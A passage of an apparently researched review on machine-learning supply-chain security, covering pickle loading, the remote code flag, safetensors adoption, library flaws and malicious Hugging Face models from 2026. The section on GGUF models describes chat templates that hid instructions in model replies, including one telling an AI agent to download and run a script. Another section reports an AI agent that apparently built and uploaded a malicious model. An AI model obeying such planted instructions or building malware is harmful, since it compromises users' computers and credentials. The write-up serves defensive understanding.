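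Bönisch and Losaria also found that `filterwarnings`, which people mostly use to hide Python's warnings, is among the 50 functions that Kaggle users call most often. They suppose that users want their notebooks to look neat. A user who hides all warnings will also hide any security warning that a library issues through Python's warning system.

### Other projects and other programmers

The largest gap in NVIDIA's analysis is that it doesn't compare ML practitioners with other Python programmers, so it can't show whether they are unusually careless. The team also analyzed more than 300 highly ranked GitHub projects in a similar way and found the same range of problems, but it gives no figures, and these were machine learning projects too.

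In *Shifting Left for Machine Learning* (2022), Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues examined 278 open-source projects that use supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. They chose active projects, mostly with at least ten contributors, and ran the static analyser Bandit on 36,022 Python scripts. After reading the flagged code to remove false alarms, they counted 3,964 security weaknesses. About 8% of the scripts had at least one.

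The largest category, with 1,328 cases, was using a potentially dangerous function. It includes loading a pickle, but also running text as code and importing the module Python uses to start other programs. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted every case without checking whether it was insecure, so their total has the same weakness as NVIDIA's.

Tools made for ordinary software can also misclassify machine learning code. Bhuiyan and colleagues give a variable named `_TOKEN` as one example of a hard-coded password, but its value is the placeholder that language models use for an unknown word. "Token" here means a piece of text, not an account key. Because of such errors, the 140 credentials that TruffleHog found and tested are more convincing than a much larger number of untested matches.

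The choice of tool also affects the findings in newer work. Siddiq and colleagues, in their study of model hubs, ran Bandit on 36,697 Hugging Face repositories that include their own code, and it flagged 2,824 of them (7.7%). Across all the hubs they studied, Bandit mainly reported minor faults, while Semgrep reported many more serious ones, such as code that builds and runs other code. Either tool's results alone would give a misleading impression of how bad the problem is.

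Researchers have compared the quality of machine learning code with that of other code. Mignard and colleagues cite a comparison of 59 deep learning systems with 59 traditional ones that found no significant difference in ten common design faults. They also cite a study of 246,599 Kaggle notebooks, which found that those without machine learning were slightly better written. These results suggest that if ML practitioners are sloppier programmers in general, the difference is small. Neither study covers how the two groups handle files from strangers.

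Professional engineers make the same mistake. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec library, which loaded saved models unsafely. An attacker could use this to run code with full control of the machine.

Some developers do notice the problem. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) analyses security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub and finds that unsafe deserialization is among the issues developers raise most often. The discussions include only developers who chose to write about security, so they don't show how many others never noticed the problem.

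The closest comparison group is the security researchers whose code Rani and Rossow examined, also with Semgrep. Their scans flagged unsafe deserialization in 611 of 1,388 releases (44%), more than any other type of weakness. Some of this code comes from research on AI security, so the group includes people who work with machine learning. Since they all work in security, most of them probably knew that pickles can run code and were loading files they had made themselves. Semgrep would flag that code in the same way as a beginner's code for opening a stranger's file.

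## How developers handle models that ship their own code

Code that loads a pickle rarely shows who made the file. The remote code flag is more informative because people mostly set it to run Python files that someone else uploaded. It is also presumably hard to set the flag without noticing that code is involved.

Siddiq and colleagues counted the models that come with their own code on five model hubs, scanned that code for weaknesses and malware, and read 612 online discussions in which developers wrote about the flag.

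### How many models come with code

Of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, 36,697 (1.74%) contained custom code. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two smaller hubs. PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab together have only 42 repositories, and the researchers counted all of them as custom.

Somebody picking a Hugging Face model at random would therefore almost never need the flag. But people choose models they have heard of, and some of those, such as DeepSeek-R1, come with code. The share of downloads that go to models with their own code would better show how often practitioners have to decide whether to use the flag.

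The count may also be somewhat too high. It included every repository that had the hub's `custom_code` tag or contained a file with one of several typical names. One of those names is `__init__.py`, which is common in Python projects, so some of the repositories may load without the flag.

In late 2022, users created fewer than a hundred model repositories a month on Hugging Face that shipped their own code. The number peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen-3. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to these releases, and an earlier rise to 3,405 in January to DeepSeek-R1. They infer this from the dates, but it is plausible because a popular release prompts thousands of people to upload their own variants. One laboratory's decision to ship code can therefore affect many users who never dealt with that laboratory. By August, the monthly number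 had fallen to 1,258.

### Many weaknesses and no confirmed malware

Repositories often contain scripts that never run when someone loads the model, so the researchers traced which files could run during loading and kept 67,009 of 128,487 for scanning.

Semgrep flagged 1,691 of the Hugging Face repositories (4.6%). Unsafe deserialization made up 65% of the weaknesses it classified there and 49% to 70% of those on the other hubs. As in the Kaggle notebooks, these are weaknesses, not malware.

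The finding is also less alarming here than it would be elsewhere. A user who has set the flag already lets the repository's author run any program, so a malicious author doesn't need a pickle. The unsafe call adds risk only if the pickle comes from someone else or an outsider can alter it.

To look for malware, the team used YARA, a tool that checks files against rules describing known malicious programs and other patterns. At least one of its 7,657 rules matched in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories (7%), but 82.5% of the matches were for a rule that identifies a 3D graphics file format. The next most common rules, with 1,260 matches each, detect references to VirtualBox and QEMU, which run virtual machines. Malware sometimes checks for a virtual machine to hide from analysts, but ordinary software can refer to one too.

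Siddiq and colleagues say in their results that these matches don't confirm malicious behaviour, but in their conclusion they describe some of them as malicious code, which goes further than the evidence. They also ran four scanners of the kind used on model hubs, including ClamAV and Picklescan, and found nothing in the code that runs during loading. That is weak evidence of safety, because those tools mainly inspect stored models rather than Python source code.

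Some of the other warnings may be false alarms caused by the word "token", which can mean an account key or a piece of text that a language model processes. Code that prepares text for a language model constantly handles the second kind, and a tool may mistake it for the first, as in the `_TOKEN` example from Bhuiyan and colleagues. Bandit reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face, and CodeQL, a third analyser, warned 34,132 times that an attacker could guess a secret by timing how long the program takes to compare it with another value. Reading a sample of these warnings by hand would show whether many are false alarms.

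### What developers write about the flag

The researchers searched for `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo` on forums, GitHub and Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers). They discarded posts where the names appeared only in pasted code. This left 297 pull requests (proposed code changes), 222 issues (bug reports and requests), 27 other GitHub discussions, 39 Hugging Face discussions and 27 Stack Overflow posts.

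Nearly half of the material is therefore pull requests, which come from people who work on software tools. A student who only downloads models is unlikely to write one. The selection also required a good deal of judgement. Two researchers separately decided which posts were relevant, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A senior colleague settled the disputed cases, but another team might have kept a rather different set.

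Siddiq and colleagues sorted the concerns into six categories:

| Category | What the posts are about |
|---|---|
| Compatibility and integration | Models that fail to load, tools that don't pass the flag on, cloud services that block remote code, conflicting library versions |
| Usability and documentation | Unclear error messages, uncertainty about where to put the flag, missing examples |
| Official support | Requests to add a model's code to the library, complaints about sudden changes, doubts about long-term support |
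| Avoiding remote code | Leaderboards that forbid the flag, attempts to do without it by copying or editing the model's files |
| Security and trust | Fear of malicious code, questions about what "trusting" a model covers |
| Misconceptions | Wrong beliefs about what the flag does |

The first three categories are mostly about making a model work, and the next two are mostly about safety, but the two groups overlap. If Hugging Face adds a model's code to its library, nobody needs the flag for that model any more, so users might request this out of impatience or concern about safety.

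The most serious misconception for security is that the flag only lets the library load metadata. Developers who believe this don't expect a program to run, even though they have read the words "remote code". Others confuse the flag with pinning a revision, so they may wrongly believe they are protected against later changes. A third group assumes the flag works the same way for every model and framework, which mostly leads to errors and wasted time.

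These posts show that the misconceptions exist, but not how common they are, because people post when something breaks. The posts leave out users who load a model successfully, whether they read the code and decided to trust it or set the flag without thinking. They also leave out users who refuse to run the code and pick another model.

Few discussions on these sites are about security. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) examines 169 GitHub issues about AI assistants in the code editor Visual Studio Code and finds that 49.1% concern fixing bugs and 8.9% concern security. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that security makes up only a small part of the activity on Stack Overflow. We would therefore expect many posts about failed loading even if every developer understood the risk.

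The search terms bias the sample in the other direction, because everyone in it had at least come across the flag. The discussions are useful for learning what a course would have to correct, but not for estimating how many people need one.

### How consent becomes routine

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces an error message from diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The message appears when a repository needs its own code and the user hasn't set the flag. It includes the name of the Python file and a link for inspecting it, and ends with an instruction to set the flag to `True` to run the code.

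The message is fairly good because it states plainly that code will run and where to read it. But the user wanted a working model, and only the last sentence tells her how to get one. Reading the file takes time and some skill, and the library can't check whether she has read it. After loading a few harmless models from respectable laboratories, she may start adding the flag routinely.

Many users may never see the message. *Free Hugs*, a blog post by the security company Checkmarx, shows instructions from Apple and Microsoft for loading their models with the flag on. People copy these instructions because each model has its own quirks and other ways of loading it often fail. According to Siddiq and colleagues, Hugging Face's model pages showed no warning about the flag beside their code examples, at least as of October 2025. None of the five hubs isolated custom code while it ran.

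Copying code is risky even for someone who checks the setting. Checkmarx points out that Python treats the quoted `"False"` as true, because it is text, not the value `False`. A malicious page could use this to turn the setting on in a line that seems to turn it off.

Tool developers have the same habit, and their choices affect everyone who uses their tools. CraftedSignal's *InstructLab Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious HuggingFace Model* (2026) describes a training script in InstructLab, a tool for adapting language models, that always set the flag to `True`. A 2026 advisory listed by Vulners, a vulnerability database, reports that lmdeploy did the same and gave users no way to opt out.

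vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, went further. As Corgea's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files* explains, two of its files turned the flag on even if the user had explicitly turned it off. The developers fixed this in version 0.18.0, and NixOS's *NIXPKGS 2026 0798* gives 0.10.1 as the first affected version. In these tools, someone else had already given consent on the user's behalf.

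None of these studies observed users deciding whether to set the flag, so the share who open the linked file first is unknown. Hugging Face might be able to estimate it by comparing how often people visit those files with how often the loading libraries download them. The estimate would show how often the message leads users to inspect the code, though a low figure wouldn't prove ignorance, since a user may reasonably trust Microsoft without reading its code.

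### Flaws that affected careful users

In 2026, security researchers described several flaws in Hugging Face's libraries that let a repository run its own code even with the flag off.

Before Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 of Transformers, in March, an attacker could run code on a user's computer by adding one entry to a model's configuration file. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that the library copied every entry in the file into its own settings, including an internal setting that selects the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate words to one another. If the entry for that setting looked like a repository name, the library downloaded a Python package from the repository and imported it, which ran the attacker's code, and then loaded the model normally.

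Even a practitioner who knew about the danger, noticed the choice and chose correctly could have fallen victim to this attack. The standard loading line exposed anyone who had an affected version and an optional package called `kernels`.

Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of affected Transformers versions before the fix, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels`, which also had to be installed for the attack to work. It argues that this second condition concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because `kernels` is common on servers with graphics processors, which often hold valuable credentials. That may be true of the damage per victim, but the condition meant that far fewer machines were at risk. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads. These users could have protected themselves by upgrading, but not by being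 more careful with the flag.

In July, Zaban and Shani described flaws in diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code while downloading a repository, then decided separately which code to load. An attacker only had to get it to load code that the check had missed.

One way to do this was to name a file `None.py`. If the user hadn't asked for a custom pipeline (the code that coordinates the parts of a model), the loader added `.py` to Python's empty value, `None`, and looked for a file of that name, which the earlier check didn't look for. The attacker's file could also include the standard pipeline, so the user got working images and saw no sign of trouble. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package*, a related group of flaws let code run even when the user had explicitly set the flag to `False`.

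Another attack was possible because the library fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, so an attacker could change the repository in between. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, too short to target a particular person. But the owner of a popular repository, or someone who had taken over the account, could repeatedly make the change and quickly undo it, affecting a few of the many people downloading it. Pinning an exact version prevents this, because both requests then fetch from the same version.

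Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in Transformers that affects people who have set the flag. In some cases the library fetches newer code than the version it checked, so a user who has read the files may run different ones. The library prints a warning but runs the code anyway.

Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws in version 0.38.0, around the start of May, so users who updated promptly were safe before the details appeared in July. For attacks that get past such checks, Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends restricting outgoing network connections, separating systems from one another and protecting credentials (quoted in Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). These measures limit what malicious code can do once it runs, whether or not the user made a mistake.

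A flaw published in September is less serious. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), a notice from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, concerns repositories that supply their own code for generating text. Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved that code on the user's computer before asking for permission to run it. If the user refused, the library didn't run the file but left it in its cache.

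The danger is that the library might later reuse the saved file while loading a model that the user does trust. Hugging Face had known of the problem for four weeks when the notice appeared on 1 September, but had given CERT/CC neither a fix nor a statement. CERT/CC advised users to inspect or clear the cache from time to time, which someone who has just refused to run a file would not normally think to do.

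## The change to file formats that hold only numbers

Since 2022, many published models have moved from pickle to safetensors. Practitioners may have become more alert to the danger of pickle, or Hugging Face and PyTorch may have changed their tools so that people got the safer format without choosing it. Alert users would have switched while safetensors was still optional, and they would have had a reason to delete their old pickle files. Users who followed their tools would have switched when the tools changed.

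### Who converted the older models

Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, looked for the shift in the histories of older Hugging Face repositories. In August 2024 they listed all 996,939 model repositories on the hub. They kept those that existed before safetensors came out in September 2022, contained a model file and had last changed in 2024, which left 1,032 they could open. These repositories had 4,889 commits (recorded changes) that involved model files.

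Only 418 of those commits (9%) added a safetensors file, and about 400 of the 418 (95.7%) came from a conversion tool that Hugging Face runs. The tool makes a safetensors copy of a PyTorch file and submits it as a pull request, so the owner only has to merge it. In about 18 commits, somebody added the file another way, mostly after November 2023, when the format was over a year old. The earliest three commits came six days after the release, from a person who had contributed to the safetensors library.

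Among repositories whose owners accepted a conversion, 394 (98.7%) still had their old PyTorch pickle files. Anyone who loads those files is still at risk. Keeping them doesn't prove that the owners were unaware of the risk, because deleting a file breaks older programs that load it by name.

The team also compared formats using each repository's last commit of each year. PyTorch's pickle-based format was the most common every year from 2019 to 2024, although its share fell from 2023 as safetensors became more common. Casey and colleagues take the trend as a sign that developers are aware of the security problem, or at least willing to address it. That goes too far, since a format's share also falls when a repository adds a file in another format and keeps the original.

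The sample probably overrepresents owners who converted. Merging a pull request counts as a change, so a repository that nobody had touched for years qualified if its owner accepted a conversion in 2024. The tool also made 131 conversions on a single day, 27 March 2024, which looks more like bulk processing than separate decisions. Casey and colleagues suspect that the spike is linked to a new version of the tool. A month before the spike, the security company HiddenLayer had shown that attackers could hijack the conversion service, because it opened submitted pickles with PyTorch's ordinary loading function.

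Across the hub, the tool had converted models in 35,094 repositories, but owners had merged only 13.9% of its pull requests and left 83.5% open. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers don't trust the tool or don't want it. However, anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many of the pull requests may have come from strangers and gone to owners who no longer looked at the repository. The share that owners merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

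### Security, speed and convenience

The same team read 418 posts and pull requests (by coincidence, the same number as the commits) from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face to find out what developers thought of safetensors. They found five themes: safe storage, adding support for the format to other software, particular models that use it, learning to work with it, and errors. The team gives no counts for the themes, so the study can't show how often security was the reason for switching.

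Some developers understood the risk. One expected industry to move to safetensors because of the security problems with pickle. When someone asked why the format was needed, another replied that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that the files loaded much faster. Casey and colleagues conclude that developers outside Hugging Face seem less concerned about pickle, but they base this on 27 pull requests with at least two human comments. Commenters on those pull requests repeatedly worried about whether the converted model still worked properly, which is sensible to check before replacing a file that other people rely on.

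Safetensors is faster than pickle for loading models, but not for saving large ones. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compares the two formats on 11 models. Safetensors files loaded 1.24 to 1.87 times faster in every case, saving about six seconds on the largest, an 18 GiB file. But for files of about 1 GiB or more, pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times faster to write. Someone who only downloads models therefore has a good reason to prefer safetensors even if they never think about attackers, while a team that often saves a large model during training has a reason to stay with pickle.

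Many people now use safetensors without choosing it. Pyrastra's developer blog post *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation* says that Hugging Face's main libraries already save and load in the format by default, and that their users "probably don't need to change anything".

### How PyTorch changed its default

Weights-only loading is a better test of whether people choose protection for themselves, because for more than two years PyTorch offered it but left it off by default. The developers introduced it in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, released in version 1.13 in November 2022, and described it as a response to arbitrary code execution. Users could turn it on for a single call, or for every call through an environment variable.

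PyTorch probably left `weights_only` off by default because turning it on would have stopped existing programs from working. From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the default would change. PyTorch's *Add warning for weights_only (#129239)* advised them to turn the setting on whenever they didn't fully control the file.

PyTorch 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, introduced the new default. PyTorch (2025) called it an important security measure in the release announcement and acknowledged that it broke backward compatibility. *BC-Breaking Change*, a more detailed notice by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, gave a recent attack as an example of the danger. An intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had disrupted the training of models, partly by hiding code in checkpoints, the files that save a model's progress. Loading only files from inside the company would not have prevented this.

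According to the notice, files with ordinary weights would load as before. Files that stored a whole model as a Python object would fail, and users would have to turn the protection off to open them. Files with NumPy arrays or other unusual objects would also fail until the user added the necessary functions to an allowlist of what the loader may call. According to PyTorch's documentation for version 2.6, the default doesn't apply when a program specifies which pickle module the loading function should use.

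Nobody seems to have counted how many people turned the setting on before January 2025. Researchers could do this by searching public code from that period for calls to PyTorch's loading function, ideally only calls that opened downloaded files.

### Libraries that switched the protection off

When the new default broke a program, the quickest repair was to add `weights_only=False`, and several people proposed exactly that:

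- For fairseq, Meta's library for language and speech models, vviitani-amd proposed adding it so that the code would work as it had before.
- For audiocraft, Meta's library for generating audio, aiknownc added it to every loading call except those in one file, which already had the safer setting.
- For the speech library Coqui TTS, gimdonghui (2025), in *Fix*, changed a shared loading function in the same way.
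- *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*, a patch by volunteers who package software for NixOS, does it for a library that saves and restores models during training.

These repairs may be reasonable if a library only opens its developers' own files, but they remove the protection for every file loaded through the same call. A user who calls the library's own loading function may never see the setting. She gets no error and may assume that PyTorch's default still protects her.

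A more cautious-looking fix, proposed for an image-segmentation tool, tries weights-only loading first and, if that fails, gives a warning and falls back to full pickle loading. This gives almost no protection, because a typical malicious pickle fails the first attempt and then runs in the second.

Other projects have moved towards the safer mode. *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints (#28097)*, a change to onnxruntime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models, turned it on explicitly in two scripts and gave malicious files as the reason. Ultralytics, the company behind the popular YOLO models for detecting objects in images, added an opt-in safe loading mode in June 2026, almost a year and a half after PyTorch made safe loading its default.

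Individual users face the same choice. PyTorch's error message suggests either turning the protection off or allowing the blocked function. In *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a post on PyTorch's forum, a user had tried the safer option, keeping weights-only loading on and allowing a NumPy function, but still got the error. The message still listed turning the protection off first.

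These are individual cases, and nobody complained about programs that kept working, so the examples can't show what share of users gave up the protection. Knowing how many models the restricted loader rejects helps in estimating that share.

### How many models still need pickle

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles, and could analyse 1,426 of them. It compared the functions each file calls with those that weights-only loading permits. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a forbidden function. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

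The default therefore works for roughly 85% of popular pickle-only repositories. The rest include widely used models, such as one for finding names in English text, from the language library flair, which has over a million downloads. Flair turns weights-only loading off so that its models will load, and Hugging Face's scanner marks the file as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless, and few users would do that.

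Two studies besides that of Kellas and colleagues measured how much pickle remains. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counted uploaded files, and *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined recently created repositories.

| Study | What it counted on Hugging Face | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | Repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, March 2025 | 44.9% contained a pickle and 21% had nothing else |
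| Ohayon and colleagues | Files uploaded over two quarters | Over 1.3 million pickles and about 900,000 safetensors files |
| Qin and colleagues | Repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | 9.3% contained a pickle |

The difference between 44.9% and 9.3% a year later suggests that popular new models are much less likely to come with a pickle. It doesn't show that pickle use as a whole fell that much, because Qin and colleagues left out all older repositories. Their more careful file checks explain little of the difference. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, but Qin and colleagues checked 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle and excluded only 580 for not needing it.

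The upload figures look worse partly because they count files. Ohayon and colleagues say users keep choosing pickle because it is convenient, but they also note that the Transformers library automatically saves a pickle called `training_args.bin`. Someone who publishes a model in safetensors may therefore upload a pickle without meaning to. Few people who download the model would need to open that file.

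Downloads are a better measure of how many people are exposed. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had about 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but Transformers loads the safetensors file when it is available, which means many of those users never opened the pickle. Pickle-only repositories had over 400 million monthly downloads. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft still published some of their models only as pickles.

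### People who don't upgrade

A new default protects only those who install it. Digregorio and colleagues looked at Keras downloads in the three weeks after the release of version 3.9.0, which contained important security fixes. That version was the most downloaded, but the next two were from 2023: 2.15.0, with 1.1 million downloads, and 2.13.1, with 900,000. No other version in the 3 series passed 500,000. The team rightly offers these figures only as a hint, because automated systems may download the same old version many times. Researchers also have a good reason to keep old versions, since an upgrade can change the results they are trying to reproduce.

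Old versions of PyTorch can expose even people who chose the safer setting. The developers of vLLM turned on weights-only loading to fix a vulnerability, but Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* explains that a malicious model could still run code if the installed PyTorch was older than 2.6.0. A memory flaw in weights-only loading became public in January 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists its severity as 8.8 out of 10, and PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

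Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two releases of the Linux distribution as still vulnerable to the flaw. The older one, bookworm, comes with PyTorch 1.13.1, which has weights-only loading but leaves it off by default. A beginner who installs PyTorch from bookworm therefore gets full pickle loading, more than a year after the PyTorch developers changed the default.

### Where people still have to decide

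Defaults and automatic tools probably caused most of the change. Hugging Face's tool produced nearly all the conversions in the older repositories, and PyTorch's new default protected people who had never heard of the setting. The evidence doesn't isolate these effects, because awareness may have grown over the same years and language models, which often come in safetensors or GGUF, became far more popular. Some practitioners were certainly aware of the risk, including the designers of safetensors and weights-only loading, whose work made it less important for everyone else to know about pickle.

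With current tools, low awareness therefore matters less for ordinary loading than it did in 2022. It matters more when a file fails to load and someone has to decide whether to turn the protection off. That decision is hard because most of the errors people see probably come from harmless models. Hugging Face's warnings are also common. About a third of the new pickles for which Qin and colleagues found a scan result were labelled "caution". Turning the protection off can become a habit, as with the remote code flag, and an attacker's file would produce much the same error as a harmless one.

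Better tools could make these decisions rarer. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, analyzes a library's source code to identify the functions its models need, and blocks the rest. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. But as Qin and colleagues point out, it rejected 36 of the 51 YOLO models, so many users of one of the most popular model families would still have to decide for themselves.

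## Malicious models uploaded to Hugging Face in 2026

Attackers uploaded several kinds of malicious model to Hugging Face in 2026. In the simplest attacks, the malicious code ran as soon as someone loaded the file. The attacks with the most reported downloads required the user to take another step, such as setting the remote code flag or running a script. Each attack exploited a mistaken belief, but not always the belief that a model file is only data.

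### Commands in a model's replies

On 27 November, Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. The scan was for a security project called Malspark. All five repositories offered models in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, and came from two accounts.

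Loading these files did not run any of the attackers' code. In the larger campaign, an account named Mir2k offered two models as "uncensored", meaning they should refuse fewer requests. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, where loaders never read. Each also had a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the model's input text. The attacker's template added a hidden instruction to begin every reply with a certain command. If the user pasted that command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, the attached program started.

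ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the malware could steal passwords saved in a browser, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

The attack depended on users believing that the command was an ordinary part of the answer. Someone who had asked how to fix a printer might well believe this, though a command in reply to a recipe request ought to raise suspicion. Knowing that a GGUF file contains no pickle wouldn't have protected either user, and might have reassured them. Here the model's output led the user to run code, whereas the Trail of Bits demonstration used code on the computer to change the output.

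The attacker also uploaded the models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and waited until 26 November to replace the templates. A user who checked the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. Pinning that version would have kept the harmless template, but the hidden program would still have been in the file.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical models for people interested in security. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This worked only if the user had let an agent run commands on the computer, but the user did not have to paste anything. Such a user presumably believed that the agent would act only on her requests. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malspark could not recover the script,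 so its purpose is unclear.

Safetensors would have stopped only part of this. Its loader rejects a file with extra data at the end, so an attacker can't hide a program there. But models in safetensors also come with chat templates, usually in a separate file, and an attacker can tamper with those in the same way.

### Two attacks through the remote code flag

On 24 November, someone published a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, named after Meta's Llama models. If a user set the remote code flag, the attacker's Python files ran before the library read any weights. The security company JFrog described the attack in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises that report.

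The repository also contained two malicious pickles and a chat template designed to run code. PyTorch's current default blocks the pickles and Transformers blocks the template, so only the flag still worked against users with up-to-date tools.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person who directed it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malicious code on its own machine, and the code published the agent's access key and database password. About five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded another fake model, this one with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

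A victim would have had to believe that the model's name identified its publisher, or that the flag was a formality. Anyone can put "llama" in a repository's name. The account behind this one was called `hfusr5488184`, which does not resemble Meta's name, so checking it would have been enough to raise doubts.

An earlier campaign used the flag to mine cryptocurrency. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a news article in Russian, reports Pluto Security's findings. From September, seven accounts published repositories that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an Alibaba language model. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are valuable for mining.

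The most popular of these repositories contained a script but no model. The script installed a mining program, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server. As in the Milan team's tests, the scanners on Hugging Face missed the threat, this time because the script was ordinary Python code with a harmful purpose.

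Calling the model a small test version was clever, because people load a test model to find out whether a server works and plan to delete it afterwards, so they have little reason to care who made it. Those who loaded this one may have believed that a model could do little harm if they used it only briefly. If their serving software set the flag for them, as lmdeploy did, they may not have made a decision.

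Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. One later version could break out of a container, an isolated environment that many teams use to limit what a program can reach, and take over the server.

### A small pickle and a fake OpenAI release

An attack in March required only that victims believe a model file is data. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that was presented as containing a Qwen2 model but held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. The pickle connected the victim's computer to the attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Even a small language model usually takes up hundreds of megabytes, so someone who knew nothing about pickle could have noticed that the file was too small. The repository had been online for three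 days when it was discovered, and no scanner on Hugging Face had flagged it.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) examines a repository with two files named as if they held LoRA weights, which are a small add-on that adapts an existing model. Opening them with PyTorch's loading function ran commands that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it in May, so avoiding it depended on users noticing the label and taking it seriously.

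Another attack in May relied on users running a script rather than loading a model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker kept the text almost word for word but added an instruction to download the repository and run the script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

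Anyone who followed that instruction knew they were running code. Their mistake was about who had written it.

### What the download counts measure

| Attack | Malicious repositories | Downloads | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle posing as Qwen2, March | 1 | 108 | *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | 1, plus 6 related ones | About 244,000 | HiddenLayer |
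| Qwen2 imitations, September and October | 31 | Over 32,000, of which 28,412 were for one repository | Antipov |
| Fake Llama and related repositories, November | 13 | Online for less than a day | ThreatRoundup |
| GGUF files, November | 5 | 2,428 | Düzgün |

The title of Düzgün's report calls the 2,428 downloads "victims", but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and automated systems download files that nobody opens.

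Opening the files did not necessarily infect a user's computer. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads. They could infect only users who had a version from 26 November or later, opened it on Windows in a program that applied the file's template, and then pasted the command. Earlier downloads contained the hidden program but not the instruction that led to it. The other 482 downloads were dangerous only to people whose AI agent could run PowerShell commands.

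The true number of victims is therefore probably far below 2,428, though it could be higher. The count had reached 2,807 by 28 November, according to Faisal, and by then Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models. A single download to a shared server can also expose everyone who uses that server.

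The largest number in the table, the fake Privacy Filter's 244,000 downloads, is the least informative. The repository collected those downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns. CSO Online (2026) opened its article with the download figure and mentioned the doubts only later. The false popularity was part of the attack because it took the repository to the top of Hugging Face's trending list, where a newcomer could easily have believed that thousands of others had already tried it safely.

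Counts of malicious models can also include uploads not meant as attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that many models flagged in earlier warnings seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them.

### Is inattention a reasonable bet?

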